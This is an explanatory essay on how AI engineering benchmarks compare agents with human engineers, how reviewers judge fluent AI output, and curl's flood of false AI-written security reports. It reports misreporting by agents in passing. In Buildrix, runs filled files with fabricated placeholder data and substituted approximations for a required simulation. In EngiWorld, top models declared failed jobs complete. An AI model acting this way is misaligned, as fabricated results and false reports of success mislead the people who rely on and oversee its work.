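ERI, a dataset from March 2026, has 57,750 questions with reference answers, all generated by GPT-5 Mini. The questions cover 55 subjects, seven kinds of request and three levels of difficulty, with 50 questions for each combination. Naser and colleagues gave about a tenth of the questions to seven models. Three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3) compared each response with GPT-5 Mini's answer and scored it from 1 to 5. GPT-5 averaged 4.48, compared with 4.31 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.30 for DeepSeek V3.1. Naser and colleagues call this near-expert performance.

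No engineer answered the questions or graded the responses, so the models' scores can't be compared with an expert's. The scores measure how well a response matches GPT-5 Mini's, as judged by three fairly small models. One result suggests that they measure engineering skill only loosely. Mistral 7B scored 3.81, slightly above Llama 3.3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. Naser and colleagues infer that size alone doesn't determine performance, but the judges may also have scored Mistral's answers highly for reasons other than correctness.

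They also claim that at most 1.7% of the reference answers contain fabrications. They reason that if GPT-5 Mini had invented something in a reference answer, the strongest models would give the correct answer, contradict the reference and lose marks. The strongest models scored 3 or less on only 1.7% of the questions.

The argument fails if the strongest models make the same mistakes as GPT-5 Mini. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong. On 45 of them, the strongest models share the mistake and get high marks for repeating it. On the other 15, they contradict the reference and lose marks. They also do badly on two hard questions with correct references. The test then flags 17 questions, or 1.7%, but the true error rate is 6%. The scores alone don't show whether this has happened or whether nearly every reference is right.

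Different models are most likely to make the same mistake on topics their training barely covered, because they then use the same familiar pattern, as they did with invented package names. If asked how to switch on the fictional power supply, GPT-5 Mini would probably write `OUTP ON`, the stronger models would write the same, and the judges would give this wrong answer full marks.

GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions, GPT-5 scored highest and GPT-4.1 Mini was a judge. All three are OpenAI models, although Naser and colleagues argue that the models that wrote, answered and judged the questions share no training pipeline. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same public text. The researchers plan to have experts check a sample of the answers, which would give a real estimate of the error rate.

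### Projects that engineers had already finished

Buildrix has a human score for every task, because each task is a project that a practitioner had already completed. The eight tasks include calibrating a building's thermal model, forecasting its occupancy for the next day, and shifting its energy use to other hours. The benchmark first appeared in June 2026, and the figures here come from a revision later that year. Jiang and colleagues ran three models from the Claude 5.5 family and three from the GPT-5.6 family, each at three reasoning levels, for a total of 414 runs.

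On clearly specified requests, the agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers 84. An agent run took nine minutes on average and cost $0.58, while the engineers reported 8 to 160 hours of work per task.

Two unusual tasks narrow the gap between the engineers' and agents' averages. The engineers scored only 27 and 56 on these tasks because the pass marks were close to their own results, so they must have averaged about 98 on the other six. The agents matched or beat the engineers on both unusual tasks, so the agents' average on the other six can't have been much above 90.

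The success rates, 79% for agents and 100% for engineers, aren't comparable. Jiang and colleagues accepted a task only if the engineer's result passed every threshold, so the engineers couldn't fail. Only one engineer did each task, and a second engineer given the same requests might well have failed some of them. Eight tasks are also too few to rank the models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, succeeded in 88% of its runs and the much larger Opus 5.5 in 78%.

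In some of the failures, the models fabricated whole files. One task required downloading weather data, but the GPT models' test environment had no network access. Nine runs filled the files with placeholder values in the right format, and the scoring script gave them 50 points. An engineer without network access would presumably have reported the problem instead of making up data. In another task, eight runs replaced the required energy simulation with approximations and included a placeholder for a model file. The Claude agents searched the machine, found an installed copy of the simulation program and scored 100 whenever the request was clear.

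Jiang and colleagues also gave the language model the engineers' advice on how to do each task. The average score fell from 77 to 74 and the success rate from 79% to 68%. Scores fell in 59 matched pairs of runs and rose in 40, a difference that could be due to chance because there were so few tasks. A heat pump task shows how advice can lower scores. Of 18 runs that received the engineer's workflow, 15 followed it step by step and got the same score as the engineer, 94.4. Eleven runs that examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature found an operating mode the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5. Advice may be more useful for systems the language model knows less about.

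### Who supplies the clear request

How the request was written had the largest effect in Buildrix. On the seven tasks with two versions, agents scored an average of 27 with the engineer's initial request and 75 with a structured one, and their success rate rose from 5% to 76%.

This exaggerates the effect on the engineering itself. Agents often did reasonable work from the initial request but delivered it in a form the script couldn't check, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones. All nine Claude runs on the weather task retrieved the right data but failed because they left out coordinate columns that nobody had asked for. A colleague would have accepted the data or asked for the missing columns. The structured request also explained how the work would be scored, and 30% of the questions used to prepare it were about scoring.

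The engineers needed a median of 65 minutes and 16 rounds of questions from a language model to produce a structured request. Jiang and colleagues consider this small next to the 8 to 160 hours the tasks originally took. But these engineers had already finished the projects, so they knew which data mattered and what a good result looked like. Some of those hours must have gone into learning this.

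In November 2026, Liu and colleagues at Oracle tested whether agents could find out a customer's requirements by asking questions. An engineer had spent four months on a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries for an internal customer. From the project's records, the researchers listed 17 requirements and six decisions that the customer had left open. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer. Fifteen models received a vague opening request, questioned the simulated customer and wrote down the requirements.

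On average, the models recovered 60% of the requirements that the opening request had withheld. Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 recovered just over 80%, and the open-weight models 42–49%. Even when the customer disclosed a fact, the models left it out of the final document 21% of the time. In one run, Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the requirements but left out the limits on response time, which were essential to the project. These percentages are approximate, because a language model decided which requirements each document contained, and people who checked a sample agreed with 70.6% of its decisions.

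Agents then had to build the system. It had to answer at least 60% of the questions correctly on Spider, a public benchmark, and at least 90 of 100 queries from the customer's work had to compile. At least 90% of queries had to get a response in under 15 seconds. The table shows the engineer's system and three of the eight agent runs.

| Who built it | Spider accuracy | Customer queries that failed | Response time for 90% of queries | All targets met |
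|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 79.9% | 6 | 9.3 s | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with a plan fixed in advance | 76.1% | 9 | 11.2 s | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, planning as it worked | 71.6% | 6 | 12.6 s | Yes |
| Grok 4.7, planning as it worked | 75.8% | 13 | 9.2 s | No |

Two of the eight agent runs met all the targets, but success was hard to repeat. Of six further runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, three finished the training and one met every target. Grok came close to the engineer on Spider, a public benchmark, but produced more than twice as many invalid queries for the customer's database, which suggests that a public benchmark is a weak substitute for the customer's own work. The comparison covers a single project with a simulated customer. The engineer also had months for about 200 evaluations, so the results don't show how agents and engineers would compare with equal time.

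Even a thorough interview can't uncover a requirement that neither side knows about. If the agent asked whether the fictional power supply should trip at 13 volts, the customer would say yes. The agent would record this correctly and still send `VOLT:PROT 13`, because neither of them knew that the number in the command is a margin rather than the trip voltage.

### Tasks made difficult on purpose

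Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, from October 2026, consists of 85 jobs in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. Each comes with a project folder of 61 files on average, including drawings, emails and superseded versions. In one job, the agent must check part of a cost estimate against drainage drawings and write a memo with the corrected figures. Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code had the best result, 50.6%. In Codex, another program for running agents, it scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3%.

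For 44 of the tasks, the engineers wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. In the memo task, stating the correct subtotal of $1,303,717.70 has a weight of 10, while points of presentation have a weight of 1. Claude Opus 5.5 checked each criterion. Using a model as judge is safer here than with ERI's five-point scale, because the engineer has already supplied the right number. Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon regrade Opus 5.5's own runs, and each agreed with the original grades on about 96% of the criteria.

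Engineers and AI agents built the other 41 tasks together. For most of these, the score also depends on how economical the design is:

score = 0.4 × p + 0.6 × G × O

Here p is the share of all constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint (those for safety and feasibility) and 0 otherwise. O measures the improvement over a plain but acceptable design, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a design at the lower limit on cost. The table applies the formula to an invented cable-sizing job with 30 constraints, in which the plain design costs $125,000 and the lower limit is $100,000.

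| Design | Constraints met | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest conceivable | 30 of 30 | $100,000 | 100% |
| Economical | 30 of 30 | $110,000 | 73% |
| Plain | 30 of 30 | $125,000 | 40% |
| Cheap, with one cable too thin to be safe | 29 of 30 | $100,000 | 39% |

The plain design and the last one have almost the same score, but a reviewer could approve only the plain one. A score of 50.6% therefore doesn't mean that the agent completed half the jobs. Han and colleagues also give a more informative figure for the jointly built tasks, where the items that Opus 5.5 delivered met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41% of the items met every hard constraint.

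Han and colleagues paid engineers an average of $4,663 for each task the engineers wrote from start to finish, but they report no score for an engineer solving someone else's task under the agents' conditions. The model's 50.6% therefore doesn't mean that it is half as good as an engineer. An engineer could also score well below 100%, since full marks on many tasks require the lowest theoretical cost.

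The jointly built tasks also went through a filter. Claude Opus 5 attempted each draft, and if it scored above a set level, another agent made the task harder. Engineers then made the tasks harder still where they could. This selection lowered the agents' scores, unlike the selection in Buildrix, which guaranteed that the engineers succeeded. The filter explains only part of the low result, because Opus 5.5 scored just 53.1% on the 44 tasks that didn't go through it.

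Han and colleagues plan to publish 29 of the tasks and keep 56 private to guard against contamination. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers have entered a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. ERI is more exposed to contamination because the whole set is public and its creators offer it for training as well as testing. EngiWorld's experts collected tasks from sources such as user guides, forums and textbooks, so models may have seen similar examples.

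For rare equipment, one leaked test could make up much of the public information about a product. If someone published a test with the answer `OUTP:START`, later models might get that question right without having learned anything else in the manual. The score would then greatly overstate how well the training data covers the product.

### Jobs in professional software

EngiWorld, also from October 2026, contains 1,301 tasks in 26 applications, from the mechanical design program SolidWorks to the circuit board editor KiCad. Gao and colleagues ran seven models on 306 of them. After each run, a program reopened the files and checked properties such as dimensions, electrical connections and simulation results. On most tasks, the models earned either all of the points or none. The table shows the two best models' average scores out of 100.

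| Type of task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in one given application | 175 | 50.3 | 44.6 |
| Choosing a suitable application | 28 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| Building a model from drawings | 36 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Improving a design | 33 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| Passing work through several given applications | 24 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Solving a problem with any software | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
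| All tasks | 306 | 44.7 | 38.6 |

Tasks that required agents to use several specified applications were by far the hardest, with only 6 of 168 runs succeeding across the seven models. Four of these tasks also had a version in which agents could choose their own software. Agents succeeded in 13 of 28 runs of that version, but in none of the 28 runs with the specified applications. This suggests that the agents could often do the engineering but lost information when moving work between programs. In one run, for example, a drawing lost its scale on import. The version with a choice of software was also easier to pass because the checks covered only the final design, not the intermediate files.

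When the two best models failed, they usually declared the job complete anyway (87% of failures for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74% for Opus 5). One agent gave a mounting hole a role that contradicted the circuit board it came from, then reported that the design met all requirements. Most of the weaker models more often ran out of steps.

Gao and colleagues compare the seven models with each other, but not with engineers. Experts built a reference solution for every task, so the tasks should be solvable, but it is unclear how long an engineer would take. All seven models scored zero on 129 tasks, and many engineers might also fail some of these within the same limits. The set-up also let an agent see only the last 15 steps of its work, a restriction that engineers do not face.

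### A case study and a blind comparison

DUCTILE is a useful case study, but it can't show whether an agent helps. Two engineers at GKN Aerospace used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to prepare load data for the strength analysis of a jet engine part. The input's file format, units and names differed from what the company's software expected, and the task also required a new correction factor of 1.04. One engineer delegated the whole job and then checked the result, while the other approved each step. Both got the same correct output.

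The agent passed all ten further runs, which were judged against output that the first engineer had produced with the agent and another expert had checked. Neither engineer did the task without the agent, so the study has no human baseline. Ten successes in ten runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues report that the company's written procedures left out steps that experienced engineers knew from practice, which had to be added during the agent's development. People who already knew the job therefore supplied part of the specification, as they did in Buildrix.

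GDPval comes closest to a direct comparison with professionals. According to Jiang and colleagues, industry experts contributed 1,320 tasks with their own finished work. Experts then compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. GDPval avoids both of ERI's main problems because people did the same tasks and people judge the results.

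However, a win rate across 44 occupations is weak evidence about engineers, and even a win rate for mechanical engineers would be weak evidence about work on a rare product. Win rates also don't measure how serious errors are. An agent could win 60 of 100 comparisons even if five of its designs had dangerous faults and none of the engineers' designs did. Graders may also prefer the longer of two answers.

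### A protocol for one unfamiliar system

A company can run a small comparison to find out how well an agent would do on its own equipment. In this invented example, a team about to use the fictional power supply wants to know whether an agent can write test scripts for it as well as the team's engineers can.

The team draws 20 tasks at random from its records of past work, so that nobody can pick tasks that favour the agent or the engineers. It writes each task in two versions, one for an ordinary SCPI supply and one for the fictional supply, to separate unfamiliarity with the product from general difficulty. Suppose the agent passes 18 of 20 tasks on the ordinary supply and 11 on the fictional one, while the engineers pass 17 and 16. The agent's much larger drop would point to a capability gap. A few extra requests that the supply can't fulfil would show whether either side notices. The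 tasks stay inside the company, and the AI provider agrees not to train on them.

Four engineers who haven't used the fictional power supply write ten scripts each, and none sees both versions of a task. The agent attempts every version three times, because in Physical-Engineering's Last Exam the best and worst of three runs on the same task differed by 15 points on average. The engineers and the agent get the same short request, the same manuals and a power supply connected to a dummy load instead of a real circuit board. They can also ask questions of a colleague, who answers from a fact sheet but volunteers nothing.

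Both sides have 45 minutes per script, and the team records all the time people spend. Suppose an engineer takes 40 minutes to write a script. With the agent, someone spends 10 minutes on the request and questions and 15 minutes checking the result. If a quarter of the agent's scripts are unusable, having an engineer rewrite them adds an average of 10 minutes per script. The total is 35 minutes, so the agent saves only five minutes per script, even if it writes each one in seconds.

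Before grading, someone outside the test removes names, puts all the scripts into one format and deletes the surrounding explanations. Two engineers who know the fictional supply well then independently grade 80 scripts in random order: the 40 human scripts and one randomly chosen agent script for each version. The team also runs every script on the dummy load, including the 80 agent scripts that the engineers don't grade.

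Suppose the graders decide as follows.

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 50 | 7 |
| First grader rejects | 5 | 18 |

They agree on 68 of the 80 scripts, or 85%. But two graders who each accept about 70% of scripts would often agree by chance. Given how many scripts each accepted, chance alone would produce agreement on 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

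kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The graders' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The graders should settle each of the 12 scripts they disagreed on with a test on the dummy load, not by a vote.

The graders could agree closely and still share a mistake, just as ERI's models could. The team can test for this by adding a few scripts with known faults, such as `VOLT:PROT 13`. If both graders accept these scripts, they have to start the grading again, using the manual.

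The graders also class every error by its consequences.

| Severity | Example | How the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | `OUTP ON` in a script that reads the error queue | An error message appears at once |
| Costly | `OUTP ON` in a script that never reads the queue | The output stays off, and someone has to find out why |
| Misleading | A log that records the requested voltage as if the script had measured it | Only by comparing the log with a voltmeter |
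| Dangerous | `VOLT:PROT 13` for a board that 15 volts would destroy | Only by raising the voltage with the board disconnected |

The team reports the number of errors in each class instead of a single combined score, because one dangerous error matters more than ten minor ones. It also decides beforehand what result would rule out using the agent without a reviewer.

A test of this size can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. If the agent makes no dangerous errors in its 20 tasks on the fictional supply, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 different tasks without a dangerous error.

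## How people review large amounts of fluent output

A reviewer usually sees only a finished answer and has limited time to decide whether to trust it. A long, fluent answer can look more reliable than a short one with the same mistake. When many answers arrive at once, the reviewer has less time for each. Experiments have mostly studied the effects of length and fluency. Evidence on the effects of volume comes mainly from software projects, which keep records of submissions and their outcomes.

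### Engineering students and GPT-5.1's mistakes

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested whether students could spot wrong solutions to physics problems. To find suitable mistakes, they gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of questions from two standard multiple-choice tests. The model answered each question with a single letter, 100 times in separate sessions.

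| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 26 |
| Correct attempts | 76% | 57% |
| Questions right on every attempt | 11 | 11 |
| Questions wrong on every attempt | 3 | 2 |

On two of the mechanics questions, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so a student who asked again would have got the same answer. The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the model had to read diagrams from screenshots, and some of its mistakes may have come from misreading them.

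Deutsch and Oca call all of these errors hallucinations, but choosing the wrong option on a physics test is closer to faulty reasoning than to fabrication, so it is easier to catch.

The reviewers were 38 engineering students at one university. All had taken or were taking mechanics, electricity and magnetism, or both, so they had some relevant expertise at the level of an introductory course. Each student judged the same four solutions, each with an answer and a brief explanation.

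| GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, correct | 26 | 12 |

The students were good at catching mistakes but somewhat too suspicious of correct work. They accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the correct ones. One sentence in the paper's results has this the wrong way round, but the figures and the discussion agree.

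Errors were easier to detect in the survey than they would be in practice, because students were asked directly whether each solution was correct, and half of the solutions were wrong. If only 50 solutions in 1,000 were wrong, students with the same error rates would reject about 46 of them, along with 200 correct ones.

Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often were worse at detecting hallucinations (a rank correlation of −0.36), but their data don't support that description. They correlated AI use with the total number of correct judgements, and 16 of the 22 wrong judgements were rejections of correct solutions, so frequent users may just have been more suspicious. Only six students in the whole survey accepted a wrong solution, which is too few to tell who is more gullible. Several of those six were highly confident, but so were most of the students, whether they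 were right or wrong.

Programmers did much worse in a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues, which Deutsch and Oca cite. More than half of ChatGPT's answers to questions from the forum Stack Overflow were wrong, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional. A programming answer also contains many details that a reader may not know, whereas the physics students had one conclusion to check against principles they had studied.

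### Longer explanations and unearned trust

People with little knowledge of a subject have to rely on how an answer looks. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recruited 301 US adults online, most without specialist knowledge. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered short trivia questions.

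Participants who read the models' normal explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would assign the higher probability to the right one about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, the figure was 75–78%. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

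In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for the long version, 34 for the short version and 9 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations raised participants' confidence in the answers. The evidence for a difference between the long and short versions was strong. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more probable if length mattered than if it didn't.

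The extra text didn't improve the participants' judgement. They would have picked out the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, which isn't a reliable difference. It is sensible to trust an answer more because it comes with reasons if those reasons help to expose mistakes. Here they didn't, presumably because the participants couldn't check them.

Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better at judging the answers than the rest. This is weak evidence about real experts, because the ratings were guesses and the participants often judged poorly. When they overruled a model on the multiple-choice questions, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. An electrical engineer has independent knowledge to draw on when reading about a resistor, but is much closer to the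 position of these participants when reading about the register map of an unfamiliar controller.

Participants were also considerably less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure", whatever the model or type of question. Steyvers and colleagues then selected cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. This was a new analysis of existing responses, so a system that adjusts its wording as it answers would need its own test.

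Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help participants give better answers themselves, since those who doubted the model had no other information to use. An engineer usually has a manual to check, so a well-placed "I am not sure" can prompt them to open it. This wouldn't help with every fabrication, because a model may be confident of `OUTP ON` for the fictional power supply, and the matching wording would then be "I am sure".

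### Fluency and conversational tone

Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rated an eloquent system with incorrect information as highly as a curt system with correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Users may have noticed the eloquent system's errors and marked it down for them, but marked it up about as much for its style. A company that chose a model by asking its staff which one they liked could therefore end up with the less accurate one.

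A conversational manner seems to have a similar effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar think a reply tailored to the user's exact question weakens people's usual scepticism about machines (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Options for verifying the information may restore some of that scepticism.

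*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two sets of prediction tasks and found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The task made more difference, with confidence matching accuracy better on census data than on data about students. This is consistent with the finding on length, because a style can raise trust in all answers equally without changing how well people tell good ones from bad. The result suggests that rewriting explanations in a plainer style won't fix poor judgement on its own.

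Spending more time reading may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with help from retrieved documents, a model's explanation or both. Time spent was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.10). Among people who saw only an ordinary explanation, those who took longer tended to be less accurate (−0.54). The slower readers may have known less to begin with, so this doesn't show that careful reading does harm. People with any of these aids were, on average, more than 60% confident in their wrong judgements. Reviewers can get new evidence from a manual or a measurement, but not from rereading a model's explanation.

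### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

These studies all examine how people judge an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) instead examines whether having an answer available stops people from admitting ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 online participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Participants needed no expertise in film, and those without AI got only about 28% of the questions right.

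Some participants had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got the questions in the study wrong. In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those with access to the model declined 6%. Because the model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using recorded answers from the model. This time, those without AI declined 44% of the questions and those with access declined 3%.

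In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In experiment 3, every question came with a reminder of the payment, and in experiment 4, the AI's advice appeared automatically instead of on request. The table shows percentages of the six questions.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
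|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. So the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given, as well as supplying answers to questions they would have left blank. It also made them much more confident. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 without money at stake and from 38 to 74 with money at stake.

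Financial incentives made people more careful. They asked for advice less often (on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and gave more correct answers when AI was available. But in that experiment, the average participant with incentives would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, most of their £0.30 basic payment, compared with about 3 cents without it.

This payment rule is the same as threshold scoring at 50%, so people who were 74% confident had good reason to answer. Their decisions roughly matched their confidence, but their confidence was wrong. The same was true of the models that Barkan and colleagues offered contracts to.

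Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because the participants didn't know that its advice was nearly always wrong. Someone whose experience of chatbots has been good could reasonably trust one on a film question, and several newer models did answer most of these questions correctly. The experiments also had no condition in which the advice was usually right, so they can't show how much people adjust their trust to a tool's quality.

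People can carry trust they formed elsewhere over to a subject the model doesn't cover. An engineer may have used a model for months on Python and popular instruments, with good results. When the model then answers a question about the fictional power supply in the same tone, the engineer has little reason to think this answer is less reliable. Without the model, the engineer would probably have said "I don't know" and opened the manual.

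None of these experiments tested practising engineers on unfamiliar equipment, and the students were working on material they had studied. Experience might even hurt when a command name is arbitrary, because an engineer who has typed `OUTP ON` many times expects it to work.

### Graders that favour longer answers

If readers prefer long answers, models trained on readers' preferences are likely to write them. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one reason explanations sound more certain than they should. Earlier research that they cite found that people generally prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and that language models acting as judges have a similar bias. The preference also appears outside AI. In an experiment on academic peer review, readers found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information.

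The length of answers can greatly change a benchmark's results. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which one language model compares answers from two others. Dubois and colleagues reported in 2024 that, on the same questions, the same version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be verbose.

Their correction estimates how much length contributed to the judge's choices and removes that part. Suppose the judge prefers model A to model B in 60% of comparisons, and A's answers are usually longer. The odds in A's favour are 60 to 40, and their natural logarithm is 0.41. A statistical model fitted to many comparisons estimates that A's extra length adds 0.60 to this logarithm. Subtracting 0.60 leaves −0.19, which means the judge would be expected to prefer A in only 45% of comparisons if both models wrote answers of equal length.

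This method narrowed the range for GPT-4 from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. WildBench uses a simpler rule that turns a narrow win into a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

Both methods treat the effect of length as a bias, which is only partly true. An answer that mentions the over-voltage setting, the error queue and the need for a dummy load is both longer and better than one that omits them. Correcting for length can remove some of the credit for these details. It also doesn't distinguish useful details from invented ones, because it only measures length. For engineering work, graders need a list of what a good answer must contain, such as the expert rubrics in Physical-Engineering's Last Exam. They also need to deduct points for anything false.

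### False vulnerability reports at curl

The curl project received fluent security reports faster than its experts could check them. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over networks, used in a huge number of devices and other programs. From 2019, the project paid bounties for reports of security flaws. Writing a false report with a chatbot takes a few minutes, but curl's maintainers had to take each one seriously because a real flaw could affect so many users.

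Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, described an early case in January 2024. Someone had reported that curl's code for WebSocket, a type of network connection, could write past the end of a block of memory. When Stenberg asked for details, the replies contained more invented explanations. He closed the report the same day because the flaw didn't exist. Another report, in May 2025, described an attack on HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that web browsers use. It named a function that curl's developers couldn't find in the library that was supposed to contain it.

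Maintainers can catch an invented function name in seconds by searching the code. A false claim about a real function takes far longer to rule out, because someone has to read the code and work out that the supposed attack is impossible. Precise details make a report look expert, but they also give the maintainers more to check.

In July 2025, Stenberg described how much time this work took. Three or four of the security team's seven members looked at each report, for between half an hour and three hours each, which comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled work per report. He estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI output and that about 5% described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. The team therefore had to read about 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, up from fewer than seven.

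The obvious AI reports can't account for all of this decline. Even without the worthless fifth, only about 6% of the reports would have described real vulnerabilities. Either many more reports relied on AI without the team recognising it, or the reports that people wrote themselves had also become worse.

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after paying out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to submit poor reports, but the change also removed the reward for skilled researchers, whose reports the programme had been set up to attract. People could still report flaws without payment.

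Some of the AI-assisted reports were very useful. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI code-analysis tools. The maintainers made about 50 fixes as a result, mostly for ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. A ban on all AI-assisted reports would have prevented these fixes.

Rogers's results probably differed because his tools examined curl's actual code and he understood the subject. A person who asks a chatbot for a vulnerability in curl may get text that resembles a typical vulnerability report, much as the fine-tuned models that Kang and colleagues studied gave typical answers to unfamiliar questions. If that person can't read the code, they can't filter out the bad reports, so someone who can read it has to.

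A project can shift some of the review work back to submitters by asking for evidence that is hard to fabricate. For a memory error, this could be a short program that makes the current version of curl crash. The maintainers can run it in a few minutes, and a reporter who can't produce one has reason to doubt the report. The same approach would work for a company's test scripts, where each submission could include a log from the real instrument and the manual page for each unusual command.

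### A reviewer with fixed hours

Companies that use AI for programming face a milder version of curl's problem. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers working with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes for other people to review) that they submitted rose to 2.09 times the baseline. Reviewers accepted about the same share as before, and the share of changes that developers later undid also stayed flat.

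The revert rate did not go up, which is good evidence against an obvious collapse in quality. It would have gone up if half of the additional changes had broken the software straight away. But developers mostly revert changes whose faults they notice, and more submissions can make faults harder to notice.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A reviewer at an equipment company has 20 hours a week to check test scripts. The company's engineers submit 40 scripts a week, so each script gets 30 minutes. Four of the 40 contain a serious fault. The reviewer catches 80% of such faults when spending 30 minutes on a script, but only 50% when spending 15 minutes. The reviewer never rejects a good script.

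The engineers then start using AI and submit 80 scripts a week. The share with a serious fault stays at 10%, so eight now have one. The reviewer can respond in several ways, and the table gives the average weekly result of each.

| | Scripts accepted | Faulty scripts accepted | Scripts left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 40 scripts, 30 minutes each | 36.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Now: 80 scripts, 15 minutes each | 76 | 4 | 0 |
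| Now: 40 scripts for 30 minutes, the rest wait | 36.8 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Now: 40 scripts for 30 minutes, the rest accepted unread | 76.8 | 4.8 | 0 |

If submissions double and the reviewer halves the time spent on each script, the reviewer accepts five times as many faults, even though the submitted scripts are no worse than before. If the reviewer still spends 30 minutes on each script, the accepted scripts are as good as before, but the company gets no more of them and the queue grows by 40 a week.

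The usual statistics would hardly change if the reviewer chose the 15-minute option. The share of scripts accepted would rise from 92% to 95%. Suppose that users previously discovered half of the accepted faults and reverted those scripts, which made up 0.4 of 36.8 scripts, or 1.1%. If users are now busier and discover only a fifth of the faults, they revert 0.8 of 76 scripts, which is also 1.1%. The revert rate stays the same even though the share of accepted scripts with a serious fault has risen from 2.2% to 5.3%.

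He and colleagues' figures don't show that this happened to their developers. Their reviewers may have had spare time, or automatic tests may have caught most faults before anyone looked. The flat revert rate is equally compatible with unchanged quality. The rate also leaves out faults that developers fix with a further change instead of a reversal, code that works but is hard to maintain, and faults that take longer to appear than the study lasted. For example, a script with `VOLT:PROT 13` could run correctly for years until the voltage rises and the protection fails to trip.

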